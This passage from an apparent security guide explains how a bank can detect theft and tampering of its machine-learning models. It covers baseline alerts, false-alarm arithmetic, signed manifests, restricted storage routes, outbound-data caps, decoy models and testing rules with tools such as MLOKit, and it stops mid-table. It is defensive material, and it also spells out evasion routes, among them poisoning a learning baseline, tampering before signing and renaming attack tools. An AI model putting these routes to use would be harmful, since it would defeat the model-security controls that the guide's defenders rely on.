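Seven days of history are enough to show the method but too few for real use. Data scientists may work on code for three weeks and then download a large dataset, so the history should cover at least one full cycle of their work.

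What to count depends on what might be stolen. Bhavin Patel's *AWS Exfiltration via Anomalous GetObject API Activity* (2024), a rule for the SIEM maker Splunk, counts each identity's GetObject calls in ten-minute periods and flags unusual numbers. Counting calls works well for training data, because copying the bank's 50,000 payment files takes at least 50,000 calls. Downloading a model may take one call or hundreds, so for models the bank should count bytes instead.

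Customers can also use ready-made baselines. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, applies a machine-learning model to an account's requests to detect unusual ones. AWS gives the example of an identity that calls S3 with no history of doing so, or from an unusual location. If the call only lists files or buckets, AWS rates the finding "Low" by default. Microsoft says Sentinel can also add true-or-false signals to AWS logs, such as whether a country is appearing for the first time or an action is unusual.

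### How many alerts are real

Each of these rules will flag some honest people, and honest people far outnumber thieves. Suppose 500 employees each use the bank's platform on 20 days a month. That makes 10,000 **user-days** (one person's activity on one day), and one of them contains a theft.

A rule has 90% recall and a **false-alarm rate** of 2%, which means that it fires on 2% of innocent user-days:

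real alerts = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200

precision = 0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.45%

So an analyst would have to investigate more than 220 alerts for each theft the rule finds. The table shows what happens when the bank improves the rule.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 200 | 0.45% |
| 2% | 100% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 5 | 15% |
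| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 47% |

Perfect recall makes almost no difference, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% makes the rule usable because, at 20 minutes per alert, the analyst's work falls from 67 hours a month to less than two.

Precision also depends on how often thefts happen, which the bank can't control and probably doesn't know. If there is one theft a year instead of one a month, the rule with a 0.05% rate raises 60 false alarms for each theft, and precision drops from 15% to about 1.5%.

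The same arithmetic applies to sequence rules, integrity rules and the whole collection of rules. Ten rules with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% each can together produce up to 50 false alarms a month.

People often judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake statisticians call the **base-rate fallacy**. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

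He then applies it to a small computer installation with two intrusions a day among 100,000 groups of log entries. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of its alarms are real.

These figures rest on assumptions about a UNIX site in 2000, and Axelsson acknowledges that real data on attempted intrusions are hard to find. He also points out that his example assumes each intrusion affects only one small group of log entries, whereas a baseline rule that tries to recognise a stolen identity may have many entries to work with. Counting user-days takes advantage of this by judging all of a user's entries for a day together. The bank may collect a million log entries a day, but it makes only 500 decisions, one for each user.

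How much precision analysts need is less certain. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and other plants, which suggest that most stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. By that standard, even 15% precision is poor. He found no such experiments in computer security, but he believed that if precision was low, security officers would learn to ignore alarms even when they had time to investigate them. Five alerts a month about the bank's most valuable models might still get proper attention, but the bank shouldn't assume so. It can check how analysts closed the last 20 alerts and how long they spent on each.

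### Setting the cut-off

A cut-off score such as 3.5 is arbitrary. If downloads followed a bell curve exactly, only about one day in 4,300 would score higher. Real downloads come in bursts, so many more harmless days will exceed the cut-off.

The bank can choose a cut-off based on how many alerts its analysts have time to investigate. Suppose they can handle 20 volume alerts a month. The bank runs the formula over the past three months, which contain 30,000 user-days, and sorts the scores. The analysts could have investigated 60 alerts in that time, so the bank sets the cut-off just below the 60th-highest score. If that score is 9.1, a cut-off of 3.5 would have produced far more alerts than the analysts could investigate.

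This fixes the number of alerts but not the share of thefts they catch. The bank needs simulated thefts to estimate that share (the recall), and it should investigate the 60 highest-scoring days in case a real theft happened on one of them.

Figures from other organisations are of limited help. Elastic gives many of its rules a "Noise" tag of Low, Medium, High or Unknown. Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components* explains that the tags reflect alert volume across all deployments and may not match a particular customer's experience. *AWS Account Discovery By Rare User*, which checks the same pair of account and user as the S3 rule but for different actions, is tagged "Medium". The rule for unfamiliar SageMaker execution roles is tagged "Unknown", which means Elastic doesn't yet have enough data to classify it. The tags also don't measure precision, so a rule with little noise can still be wrong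 every time it fires.

### New staff, new projects and retraining

The usual objection to baselines is that data scientists' work changes too much to define what is normal. A new employee has no past activity to compare against. A new project brings new models and datasets, and when the bank retrains its models at the end of a quarter, volumes rise everywhere at once. Elastic's *Unusual AWS Command for a User* lists similar causes of false alarms for its per-user rule: manual troubleshooting, changed automation scripts and new services.

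Peer groups help with new employees. In Moreau's first month, the bank can compare her activity with her team's instead of with her own short history. It should also keep a fixed volume limit for her, because an intruder who took over her new account would otherwise be harder to detect that month.

For new projects, the bank can use managers' existing lists of who is assigned to each project. When a manager adds Lind to the credit project, the first-seen rule can treat that project's models as known to her. The rule then fires mainly when someone uses a model outside their assigned projects. Its accuracy depends on managers keeping the lists up to date, and an intruder who can edit a list can give himself permission. The bank should therefore send changes to the lists to the SIEM too.

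Retraining is easier to handle because it follows a schedule and mostly runs under known roles. The obvious fix is an exclusion for the retraining pipeline. For its SageMaker rule, Elastic suggests excluding known automation roles once the defender has validated them. That removes the noise, but it also hides anyone who steals the role's credentials. A narrower exclusion covers only the pipeline's expected behaviour:

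```
exclude a download from the volume rule only if:
    the identity is the fraud-retraining role
    and the source is the bank's cloud network
    and the file is in the fraud training dataset
    and a retraining job is running
```

If a thief uses the role's credentials from home, the second condition fails and the volume rule still applies. If the thief uses them to fetch the treasury model, the third condition fails.

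Each exclusion should have an owner and an expiry date. If the bank retires a pipeline but keeps its exclusion, the exclusion can suppress alerts about downloads by an intruder who finds the pipeline's old credentials. When an exclusion expires, the owner can renew it after checking which download alerts it suppressed in the past quarter.

### An intruder who is already present

A baseline includes whatever happened during the learning period as normal. Axelsson warns that an attacker could train the system to accept his activity as normal. At the bank, a thief might already be copying data when the volume rule's learning period begins.

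The median gives some protection. The table shows how a 40-gigabyte day scores after the last few days of Moreau's history are replaced with days of the same size. The scores use the minimum deviation of 1 gigabyte.

| Days of theft in the history | Median | Median absolute deviation | Score of the next 40 GB day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 3 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 of 7 | 40 | 1 (the minimum) | 0 |

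Three days of theft only halve the score. On the fourth day, theft becomes Moreau's baseline and the rule stops working. A 60-day history would take much longer to corrupt, although a patient thief could still do it by raising the volume a little each week.

Comparing Moreau with her teammates would show that she downloads ten times as much as any of them. A fixed limit, such as 20 gigabytes a day per person, would work even if the thief had corrupted everyone's activity history.

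First-seen rules have the same weakness. If the thief downloaded the treasury model once during the learning period, that pair of user and model is already known, and later downloads won't raise an alert. Before turning the rule on, the bank can list every such pair from the past 90 days and send each model's owner the names. The owner of the treasury pricing model can say at once whether Moreau belongs on the list. This takes a few hours and may find a theft that has already happened.

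### Adding up weak signals

Since one unusual action is weak evidence, the bank can wait until several occur together. The next example uses three signals, with invented rates for one user-day:

- **New model**: occurs in 60% of thefts and on 2% of innocent user-days
- **New network**: occurs in 50% of thefts and on 1% of innocent user-days
- **Unusual volume**: occurs in 40% of thefts and on 1% of innocent user-days

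Each signal adds one point to the user's score for the day. If the signals occur independently of each other, the 10,000 user-days give these results:

| The bank alerts at | Recall | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point or more | 88% | 395 | 0.2% |
| 2 points or more | 50% | 5 | 9% |
| 3 points | 12% | 0.02 | 86% |

Requiring two points removes nearly all the false alarms but misses half of the thefts, including the one in which a thief takes a single new model from inside the bank's network. The bank could alert on one point for its few most valuable models and accept the extra work.

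In practice, the signals aren't independent. If the bank lends Lind to the treasury team for a week, she may work from another office, open a new model and download a large dataset on the same morning. The bank will therefore get more than five false alarms, and it has to run the score on its own past logs to find out how many.

Related signals can inflate a score. The query in *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) counts six indicators of misuse of hosted language models. Two indicators generally make the risk medium, three make it high and four make it critical. A person who sends 51 requests in two hours, and no others that week, meets three indicators: more than 20 requests an hour, more than 50 in total, and more than 10 in a single day. The query rates the risk as high, although all three indicators measure the same burst of work. In the bank's score, "many files"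 and "many gigabytes" should likewise share one point.

Elastic combines signals differently for long-term AWS access keys, which don't expire automatically. *AWS IAM Long-Term Creds Abuse Coverage* describes one rule that fires when someone uses a key from a new source address. Travel or a change of office network can cause this, so a second rule fires only if there is at least one other open alert as well. The list at detection.fyi shows the combined rule with the tag "Noise: Low". The bank could do the same with its first-seen rule for models, and call an analyst only when the same identity also triggers the volume rule or the theft sequence.

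## Alerting on broken integrity checks, forbidden routes and decoys

Sequence rules and baseline rules can't reliably distinguish theft from normal work, because honest staff look up and download models too. The alternative is to change the platform so that honest staff no longer need to do what a thief has to do, and then to alert whenever someone does it.

If people at the bank download finished models 600 times a month, a thief's download is one more permitted read among hundreds. If the bank gives data scientists another way to test models and stops them downloading the files, the expected number of downloads by people falls to zero, and a single one justifies a phone call. Few innocent events would trigger a rule that alerts on any such download, so it avoids most of the false alarms that make baseline rules burdensome. But the people who build and use the platform have to change how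 they work before the rule is useful.

RAND (2024), a research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts about protecting the weights of the most advanced AI models. It recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places and calls centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls. Detection is one such control, since the bank can't define a forbidden download if copies of the fraud model sit in a dozen project buckets. RAND considered only theft, mostly of models that take up terabytes. The same reasoning applies to tampering and to smaller models, though smaller files are easier to smuggle out.

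### Checking a model from training to loading

An integrity check on a model has six steps:

1. **Hash the files when training ends.** The training pipeline computes a hash of each file in the model and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash.
2. **Sign the manifest.** The pipeline uses a private key to produce a signature that anyone with the matching public key can check.
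3. **Store the manifest apart from the model.** Accounts that can write model files should have no write access to the manifests.
4. **Verify at registration.** The registry recomputes the hashes and rejects a version that doesn't match its manifest.
5. **Verify again just before loading.** The machine that will run the model repeats the check on its own copy.
6. **Alert on any failure.** The check sends its result to the SIEM.

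The timing follows *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The paper advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also advises making the last check immediately before loading, which leaves little time to change the file in between.

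The signature prevents an intruder from writing a convincing new manifest, and separate storage makes it harder for him to delete the manifest or swap it for an old one. The check at loading should cover all of these:

```
before loading a model:
    find the manifest for this model and version
    if there is no manifest
            or the signature is invalid
            or the signer is not the training pipeline
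            or the manifest names another model or version:
        refuse to load the model and raise an alert
    for each file in the model:
        if the file is not in the manifest
                or its hash is different:
            refuse to load the model and raise an alert
    record that the check passed
```

The version condition matters because old models also have valid signatures. If the bank withdrew version 5 because it missed a type of fraud, an intruder could replace version 7's files and manifest with version 5's, and every hash would still match.

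SageMaker unpacks a model's archive before the bank's own code starts, so the manifest needs the hashes of the files inside the archive as well as the hash of the archive. The last line of the pseudocode makes a second rule possible, which alerts when an endpoint starts serving a model without a record of a passed check. This rule is needed because an intruder who turned off the check would produce no failures.

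### A replaced file, and who can defeat the check

Suppose an intruder with Moreau's login replaces the weights of the fraud model. The times and shortened hashes are invented.

| Time | Event | Hash of the weights file |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 16:40 | Training ends, and the pipeline signs the manifest | 4c1e… |
| 12 May, 17:05 | The registry verifies version 7 and accepts it | 4c1e… |
| 14 May, 02:31 | The intruder uploads an altered file under the same name | b70a… |
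| 14 May, 09:00 | The endpoint adds a machine, which hashes its copy | b70a… |

At 09:00 the new machine's integrity check returns b70a, but the manifest lists 4c1e, so the machine raises an alert and does not load the model. The endpoint's other machines still run the original model.

A rule for overwritten files would have fired at 02:31, more than six hours earlier, but it needs data events from the bucket. The hash check works even if the bank never turned those on. To shorten the delay, the bank can also rehash all finished models every night. A mismatch doesn't identify the intruder, so the analyst still needs the storage log to see that he used Moreau's login.

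Some intruders can defeat the check:

| What the intruder controls | Hash without a signature | Signed hash |
|---|---|---|
| The model file | Alert | Alert |
| The model file and the stored hash | No alert | Alert |
| The model file, the stored hash and the signing step | No alert | No alert |
| The training code or data, before signing | No alert | No alert |
| The code that performs the check | No alert | No alert |

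The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing forces attackers to compromise both the system that produces the model and the one that signs it. This is true only if the bank keeps the two separate. If the training role can write models and also request signatures, an intruder with that role can tamper with a model and get it signed. The bank should give signing to a separate service that accepts only the output of a completed training job.

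It can then compare signatures with jobs:

```
for each signature under the training pipeline's identity:
    if no training job has just produced a model
            with these hashes:
        raise an alert
```

If the bank keeps its signing key in AWS's Key Management Service, CloudTrail logs each use of the key as a Sign event. The signing service should also log the hashes so that the rule can match them to a job.

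For the last row of the table, the bank can compare the configuration of the machines that run the check with a known-good copy. RAND lists frequent comparisons like this among its measures against criminal groups and insiders.

### Signing tools and their adoption

The bank can use an existing signature format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as working with models of any format or size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published that June, sets out the format. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

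A company can sign with its existing keys or with Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to a login. These certificates reduce the risk from a leaked key, but someone who steals the login may be able to obtain a certificate.

The best-documented adopters are websites that distribute models to the public. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has since March 2025 signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs them just before publication, so customers can detect later tampering. A model altered earlier in NVIDIA's pipeline would still get a valid signature, unless another check found the change first.

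OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, under the uploader's identity, and Sigstore logs every signature. This suits a public site, where the main question is who published a model. At the bank, however, a thief who uploaded a tampered model with Moreau's login would receive a valid signature in her name, so the check above accepts only the training pipeline as signer.

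Neither account reports how many altered models the checks have caught. They show that signing works on large public catalogues, which is weaker evidence than a record of intruders found in a company's private registry.

### One permitted route out of storage

Signatures don't protect against a thief who only copies the model. To guard against copying, the bank can change the policy on the bucket of finished models so that only the deployment role can read the files, and only through the private connection between the bank's cloud network and S3. Hawkins also recommends restricting the addresses that can reach artifact storage.

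The rule follows directly from the policy:

```
for each attempt to read or copy a finished model's file:
    if the identity is the deployment role
            and the request used the private connection:
        do nothing
    else if S3 denied the request:
        raise an alert
    else:
        raise an urgent alert, because the policy has failed
```

When the thief tries to download the fraud model with Moreau's login at 02:17, S3 denies the request and CloudTrail records an AccessDenied error. This rule's main evidence is failed requests like this one, which the sequence rule for theft ignores.

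An intruder with enough access could reopen a route before using it. He could edit the bucket's policy, set up automatic copying to another bucket, or add himself to the accounts that can take on the deployment role. All three are management events, so the bank can alert on any such change made without an approved request.

Lind still has to test models. RAND proposes that even authorised users should reach weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy, because anyone with direct read access can copy them easily. Lind could submit a test dataset to an evaluation service and receive the model's scores. The service should run only code the bank has reviewed, since code written by Lind, or by a thief using her login, could write the weights into the results. RAND warns that even narrow functions can leak a model. For example, a function that returns one weight at a time will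 return all of them if someone calls it often enough.

### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who takes over an endpoint machine already has access to the model and doesn't need to read the bucket, but he still has to get the file out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reason for capping outgoing data: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever method he used.

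Suppose the bank's endpoint returns a million scores a day at 200 bytes each, or 200 megabytes. If the bank caps the endpoint's outgoing data at 300 megabytes a day, a thief has 100 megabytes a day to use:

days needed = size of the model / spare capacity per day = 4,000 MB / 100 MB = 40

If he can compress the file to a quarter of its size, he needs only 10 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this problem for language models and still describes upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences. With the same spare capacity, a two-terabyte model would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to steal. But a service that sends text to millions of people would need a much looser cap than the bank's.

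The bank can also alert on replies sent without a request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which every message that leaves the server must match an incoming request. An outgoing message with no matching payment would break that rule. The paper also reports that the AI company Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its models.

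Some experts RAND interviewed thought these caps on output were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to it. The bank's endpoint is an easy case because its replies are short and nearly the same size.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a physical limit on bandwidth in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, their draft standard for AI laboratories facing the most capable governments. The limit is intended to prevent theft of the weights even if other security measures fail. Anything above it would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which they acknowledge may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The bank has no reason to impose such a limit to protect a fraud model.

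### Decoy models and datasets

A **decoy** is a model or dataset that no job or person needs, so any download of it is suspect. RAND's measures against criminal groups and insiders include "effective honeypots" (honeypot is a common name for a decoy).

Decoys are most useful where the bank can't restrict read access. An attempted download by a person from the bucket of finished models already raises an alert. But data scientists need to read training data and models still in development, so a decoy belongs among those.

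A thief should have no easy way to tell it from the real thing:

- **Name and record.** The name follows the team's usual pattern, and the registry entry has a plausible owner, date and description. The word "decoy" appears nowhere that a data scientist's login can read.
- **Contents.** The file is a working model of the usual size and format, which the bank trained on invented payments. A decoy dataset likewise contains invented customers, because a thief may succeed in taking it.
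- **Age.** The bank updates the decoy about as often as the models around it.

A decoy must also not interfere with real work. If the bank registered a decoy as the newest version of the fraud model, a script that deploys the latest version might start using it on live payments. A decoy file in the folder of real payments could be included in the next training run. Decoys should therefore have their own names and folders.

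Whether a thief touches one depends on how much he takes. Suppose the development bucket holds ten real models and two decoys, and he chooses at random:

| Models taken | Chance that at least one is a decoy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 68% |
| All 12 | 100% |

Decoys work best against intruders who copy everything they find. A thief who wants the fraud model and knows its name will probably leave them alone.

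Several automated tools will also open a decoy. Backup software copies it, malware scanners read it, and services that search storage for personal data may sample it. The bank's nightly rehash will read it too if it covers that bucket, and a curious colleague might open it. A script that only lists models doesn't download the file, so the rule should fire only on downloads. The bank can leave a new decoy in place for a month with its alerts turned off and note what reads it. It should then exclude each tool by both identity and source address, as narrowly as it excludes the retraining pipeline from the volume rule.

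### Extra work, exceptions and data poisoned before signing

Much of the burden of this approach falls on researchers. RAND found that its experts argued most about the stricter measures expected to reduce productivity. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

Signing is the smaller burden because a pipeline can do it automatically. In the Kaggle prototype, authors kept their usual upload tools. Hashing a 4-gigabyte model like the bank's takes eight seconds at 500 megabytes a second. Two terabytes would take over an hour at that speed, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI recommends hashing the files of large models in parallel.

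Losing direct access to the files is harder on researchers. Lind may need to look inside a model to find out why it misjudges a merchant, and she can't do that through a service that returns only scores. The bank could give her a monitored machine inside the private network for that work. It could also apply the restriction only to finished models so that experiments stay quick.

Exceptions are a more serious threat to the rule. An auditor may want a copy of the model, an old script may still read the bucket, or a team may want to run the model on its own server. Each exception gives a thief another permitted route. After enough exceptions, the bank can no longer rely on the rule to identify a theft and has to go back to judging which downloads are normal.

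The bank can find out how bad this will be by recording reads for a month before it blocks any. Suppose that of the 600 downloads, 560 are for testing, 30 come from one old script and 10 have other reasons. The evaluation service can replace the test downloads, and someone can rewrite the script. For the other 10, the bank can grant temporary permission that names a person, a file and an end date. If there were 200 of these instead of 10, the bucket wouldn't be ready for this kind of rule.

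Copies outside the bucket are also exceptions, even if nobody approved them. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expected this to become less common. A thief who finds such a copy does not need to use the restricted route. Hawkins advises deleting old artifacts regularly, which leaves fewer copies to find.

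The third objection is that you can't tell from a hash what went into the model. If an intruder changes 400 labels on Monday and the pipeline trains and signs a model on Tuesday, the poisoned model passes every check. Ordinary software has the same problem. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, points to the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy recommends scanning models for malicious code as well as signing them. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells such a scanner, but the advice is sound. However, a scan for malicious code won't find wrong labels.

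Signing the data helps with part of this. The OMS format can cover dataset files, according to Maruseac and colleagues, so the ingestion job could sign each night's payments as it saves them. A later change to an old file would then cause a mismatch. If each model's signed record also lists its training data, the bank can see which models to retrain.

Neither measure helps if the data was already bad when it arrived, for example when a fraudster makes small payments that the bank itself labels "honest". Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of such data an open research problem. Their draft standard would hold outside data in an isolated area until it has passed automated checks and human review. The bank could similarly hold each night's payment data for a day and compare every merchant's fraud rate with the previous month's. A fraudster who adds only a few payments a week might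 still go undetected.

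## Testing rules with simulated attacks

A detection rule can stop working without anyone noticing, because a broken rule and a month without thefts both produce no alerts. In a simulated attack, the tester knows when the theft happened and which login it used. If no alert arrives, something between the log and the analyst has failed.

It's less clear what the bank learns when the alert does arrive. The bank's own tester carried out the simulated theft, possibly with the same tool that the rule's author used, and a real intruder may do things differently.

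### One test from start to finish

Suppose the bank wants to test the stricter of its SageMaker theft rules, which fires when someone looks up a model and then downloads that model's file. The test has eight steps:

1. Get written permission. It should name the tester, the login, the accounts and buckets in scope, the dates, and a person who can stop the test. The head of the security team should know about it even if the analysts on duty don't.
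2. Set up an isolated workspace. This is a separate AWS account with a small model that the tester trained on invented payments, so a lost copy does no harm. The account's logs should reach the SIEM by the same route as the bank's real ones, and the rule's table of model locations should include the test model.
3. Confirm that logging works. The tester downloads an unrelated file, and a colleague finds the entry in the SIEM.
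4. Write down the expected events before starting. Vectra AI's *Execute Commands on EC2 Instance via User Data* does this for an attack on an ordinary cloud machine, with the event name and the required permission beside each of the attacker's actions.
5. Carry out the theft with the test login, and note the time of each action in UTC, the time zone CloudTrail uses.
6. Compare the log entries with the list of expected events.
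7. Check that the alert names the right account and model, and record how long it took to arrive.
8. Clean up. The tester deletes the login and every copy of the model, undoes any changed settings, and marks the alert as a test so that it doesn't count towards the rule's precision.

If there is no alert, the tester can trace the fault by checking how far the download's log entry got:

| What the tester finds | Likely fault |
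|---|---|
| The download worked, but CloudTrail has no entry | Data events are off for that bucket |
| CloudTrail has the entry, but the SIEM doesn't | The SIEM isn't collecting that log |
| The SIEM has the entry, but the rule's query doesn't match it | The query has a wrong field or condition |
| The query matches when an analyst runs it by hand | The schedule, an exclusion or the alert's destination is wrong |

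Here is an invented test that succeeded:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:21 | The tester looks up the test model |
| 10:24 | The tester downloads its file |
| 10:29 | The entry for the download reaches the SIEM |
| 10:30 | The rule, which runs every 15 minutes, matches both events |
| 10:31 | The alert reaches the analysts' queue |
| 10:52 | An analyst opens it |

The alert took seven minutes, partly by luck. If the entry had reached the SIEM just after the 10:30 run, the rule wouldn't have matched it until 10:45. With a log delay of five minutes, the longest wait is about 5 + 15 + 1 = 21 minutes. A thief can download a 4-gigabyte model in less time, so the bank should expect this alert to limit further theft rather than save the first model.

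Log delay can also make a rule miss events. For example, the rule for overwritten models might run every 15 minutes and search the last 15 minutes of events. If an intruder uploads a file at 10:28 and the log entry arrives at 10:33, the 10:30 run is too early to find it, and the 10:45 run searches only from 10:30 onwards. With a constant five-minute delay, the rule would miss a third of all uploads, yet a single test at a random time would pass two times out of three. Searching the last 25 minutes in each run would catch these uploads, but the rule would then need to avoid alerting twice on the same upload.

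An isolated workspace may have different settings from the real platform, so the tester should also put a harmless model in the real bucket of finished models and download it from there. The workspace also has no history, so baseline rules have nothing to compare the test with. To test those rules, the bank could ask Lind for permission to simulate a theft using her account. Afterwards, the bank should remove the test downloads from her history, or the first-seen rule will treat the downloaded model as one she normally uses.

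### MLOKit as a test instrument

MLOKit attacks platforms through their own APIs, so it leaves the same types of log entry as other software that uses them. X-Force Red released version 1.0 in January 2025 for Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Vertex AI. Version 1.1, released in June 2025, added support for SageMaker and MLflow, as well as new modules, and version 1.2 has followed. Testers should record which version they ran, since a new release may produce different events.

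Hawkins's slides give the official repository as MLOKit in the xforcered account on GitHub. Copies exist elsewhere, but someone could have altered one to steal the working login that the tester gives the program.

Version 1.1 has nine modules, but not every module works on every platform. The table pairs the modules with the events that Hawkins lists for his rules and the events that the bank's rules use.

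| Module | Events to expect | Rule that should fire |
|---|---|---|
| check, list-projects | These vary by platform | None |
| list-models | SageMaker: ListModels. Azure: model reads. MLflow: a search of model versions | Lookup rule, stored without calling an analyst |
| list-datasets | Azure: dataset reads | Lookup rule, stored without calling an analyst |
| download-model | SageMaker: DescribeModel, GetBucketVersioning, GetObject. Azure: model and datastore reads, GetBlob. Vertex AI: an export, then downloads. MLflow: get-artifact requests | Model theft |
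| download-dataset | Azure: dataset and datastore reads, GetBlob. BigML: its own activity records | Data extraction |
| poison-model | SageMaker: PutObject. Azure: PutBlob | Write to a finished model's location, and the hash check at the next load |
| list-notebooks | SageMaker: ListNotebookInstances | None |
| add-notebook-trigger | SageMaker: the events for stopping the notebook, creating the start-up script, attaching it and restarting the notebook | Start-up script rules |

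The tester should treat the middle column as a prediction and correct it after the first run. Large uploads, for example, may appear as multipart events instead of PutObject.

Testing some rules requires more than one module. Hawkins's SageMaker theft rule requires both ListModels and DescribeModel, which probably come from different modules. If the tester already knows the model's name and runs only download-model, the rule may not fire even though it works as intended. The stricter rule should fire either way, since it doesn't require ListModels.

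MLOKit also leaves traces of its own. Its default user agent contains the tool's name, so Hawkins suggests searching MLflow's log for "mlokit". When MLOKit copies a dataset from BigML, it saves the file under a name that starts with "MLOKit-" and ends in eight random characters, according to Hawkins and Thompson. Defenders can search employees' computers for that name, but it doesn't appear in the platform's log.

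A rule that matches MLOKit's name takes little effort and rarely raises false alarms, so it is worth having. Datadog's *User agent associated with penetration testing tool observed* describes a similar rule, which searches cloud audit logs for the user agents of known testing tools. However, MLOKit is open source, so anyone can change the name before using it. The bank should keep this rule separate and ignore its alerts when deciding whether a theft test passed. Otherwise, a test could pass only because the tester left the name unchanged.

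Datadog suggests suppressing alerts for the identity or address of an organisation's own testing tool. If the bank does this, it should suppress only the tool-name rule, and only until the test ends. Suppressing every rule would stop the theft rule from firing during its own test, and would later hide the activity of anyone who stole the test login.

### Poisoning tests with harmless files

Rules for model poisoning check who wrote a file, where and when, or whether its hash changed, so testing them doesn't require a malicious file. The tester can add a text file containing the test's reference number to the harmless model's archive and upload the result over the original. MLOKit's poison-model module can upload the modified archive, since it uploads whatever folder the tester gives it.

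The upload should trigger the rule for writes to a finished model's location. The tester then starts a test endpoint that receives no real payments. Its integrity check should find the extra file, refuse to load the model and raise a second alert. If the check fails, the endpoint loads a working model with a harmless text file beside it. Hawkins likewise recommends running poisoning tests outside production.

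The tester can also replace version 7's file and manifest with version 5's. The older file and manifest are both genuine and correctly signed, so only a check that compares version numbers will stop the model from loading.

To simulate data poisoning, the tester changes some labels in a dataset of invented payments that no real model uses. This should trigger the rule for overwritten files. An analyst can also practise comparing the old and new files and counting the changed labels, which the alert doesn't do.

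Start-up scripts need more thought because one rule detects any change to a lifecycle configuration, while Elastic's rule for suspicious scripts searches the decoded text for certain terms. A script that prints one line of text triggers only the first. To trigger Elastic's rule safely, the tester can add a comment, which does nothing when the script runs, containing the search term "authorized_keys", the name of a file that controls remote logins. If the rule fires, the decoding and the search both work, but the test also shows that a harmless comment can raise an alert.

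### What other simulation tools cover

Several general tools simulate attacks in the cloud, but none replaces MLOKit for copying a model from a registry.

Stratus Red Team is the closest. Datadog released it in January 2022 with attacks on AWS, and an outside contributor added Azure attacks that June. Its AWS catalogue includes a malicious start-up script on a SageMaker notebook, so the bank can use it as a second program for testing the same rules. Another attack changes the policy on an S3 bucket to give an outside account access, which can test the rule for changes to the bank's one permitted route.

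Red Canary's Atomic Red Team is a library of short tests, each for one ATT&CK technique. Most of them run on servers and employees' computers, though some cover cloud services. The library is useful for testing rules that detect what an intruder does before the theft, such as searching a workstation for credentials.

MITRE's main tool is Caldera, which automates simulated intrusions. A plug-in called Arsenal adds attacks from ATLAS and builds on Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for attacking models through their inputs. Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML Targets on Cloud* describes a similar commercial product, which runs query-based model extraction and two other attacks against models on Azure Machine Learning or SageMaker. The product needs only an endpoint that accepts an input and returns a label or probabilities.

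A buyer might expect a Dreadnode "extraction" test to trigger a rule for model theft, but it can't, because the test never touches the model's file. The bank can use the test to check whether it notices an unusual number of requests, if it has turned on data events for the endpoint.

### Replaying old logs and checking fields

A live test takes a tester most of a day, so the bank can't run one every time someone edits a rule. But it can save the log entries from each test and run the edited rule over them in seconds. Software developers call this a regression test.

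```
for each saved log:
    set the rule's clock to the time of the original test
    run the edited rule over the log
    if the number of alerts is not the expected number:
        reject the edit
```

The clock matters because a rule that searches the last 24 hours will find nothing in a log from March. The saved logs should include harmless activity as well as attacks:

| Saved log | Expected alerts from the stricter theft rule |
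|---|---|
| The theft with MLOKit | 1 |
| A theft through the registry's packages | 1 |
| Lind's lookup and unrelated download | 0 |
| A normal deployment | 0 |

Suppose an analyst tires of false alarms about deployments by a role called fraud-deploy and excludes every role whose name contains "fraud". The false alarms stop, but the exclusion also covers fraud-research, the role used for the test login in the MLOKit log. The replay now returns no alerts instead of one, so the analyst sees the mistake before the edit goes live.

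A replay uses saved log entries, so it can't reveal that the platform's logs have changed. The bank also needs a daily check on new entries. For every field that a rule uses, the check calculates the share of yesterday's entries in which the field was empty. If sourceIdentity is normally missing from 3% of downloads but is now missing from all of them, someone may have moved the data scientists to the newer version of Studio. The check should also raise an alert when a normally busy log has no entries.

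Finally, a scheduled job can simulate a small theft each morning by looking up a harmless model and downloading it. If the alert doesn't arrive within half an hour, the job calls an engineer. Nobody needs to investigate the expected alert, but the exemption should cover only this job, model and time of day.

| Fault | Replay of saved logs | Field check | Daily simulated theft |
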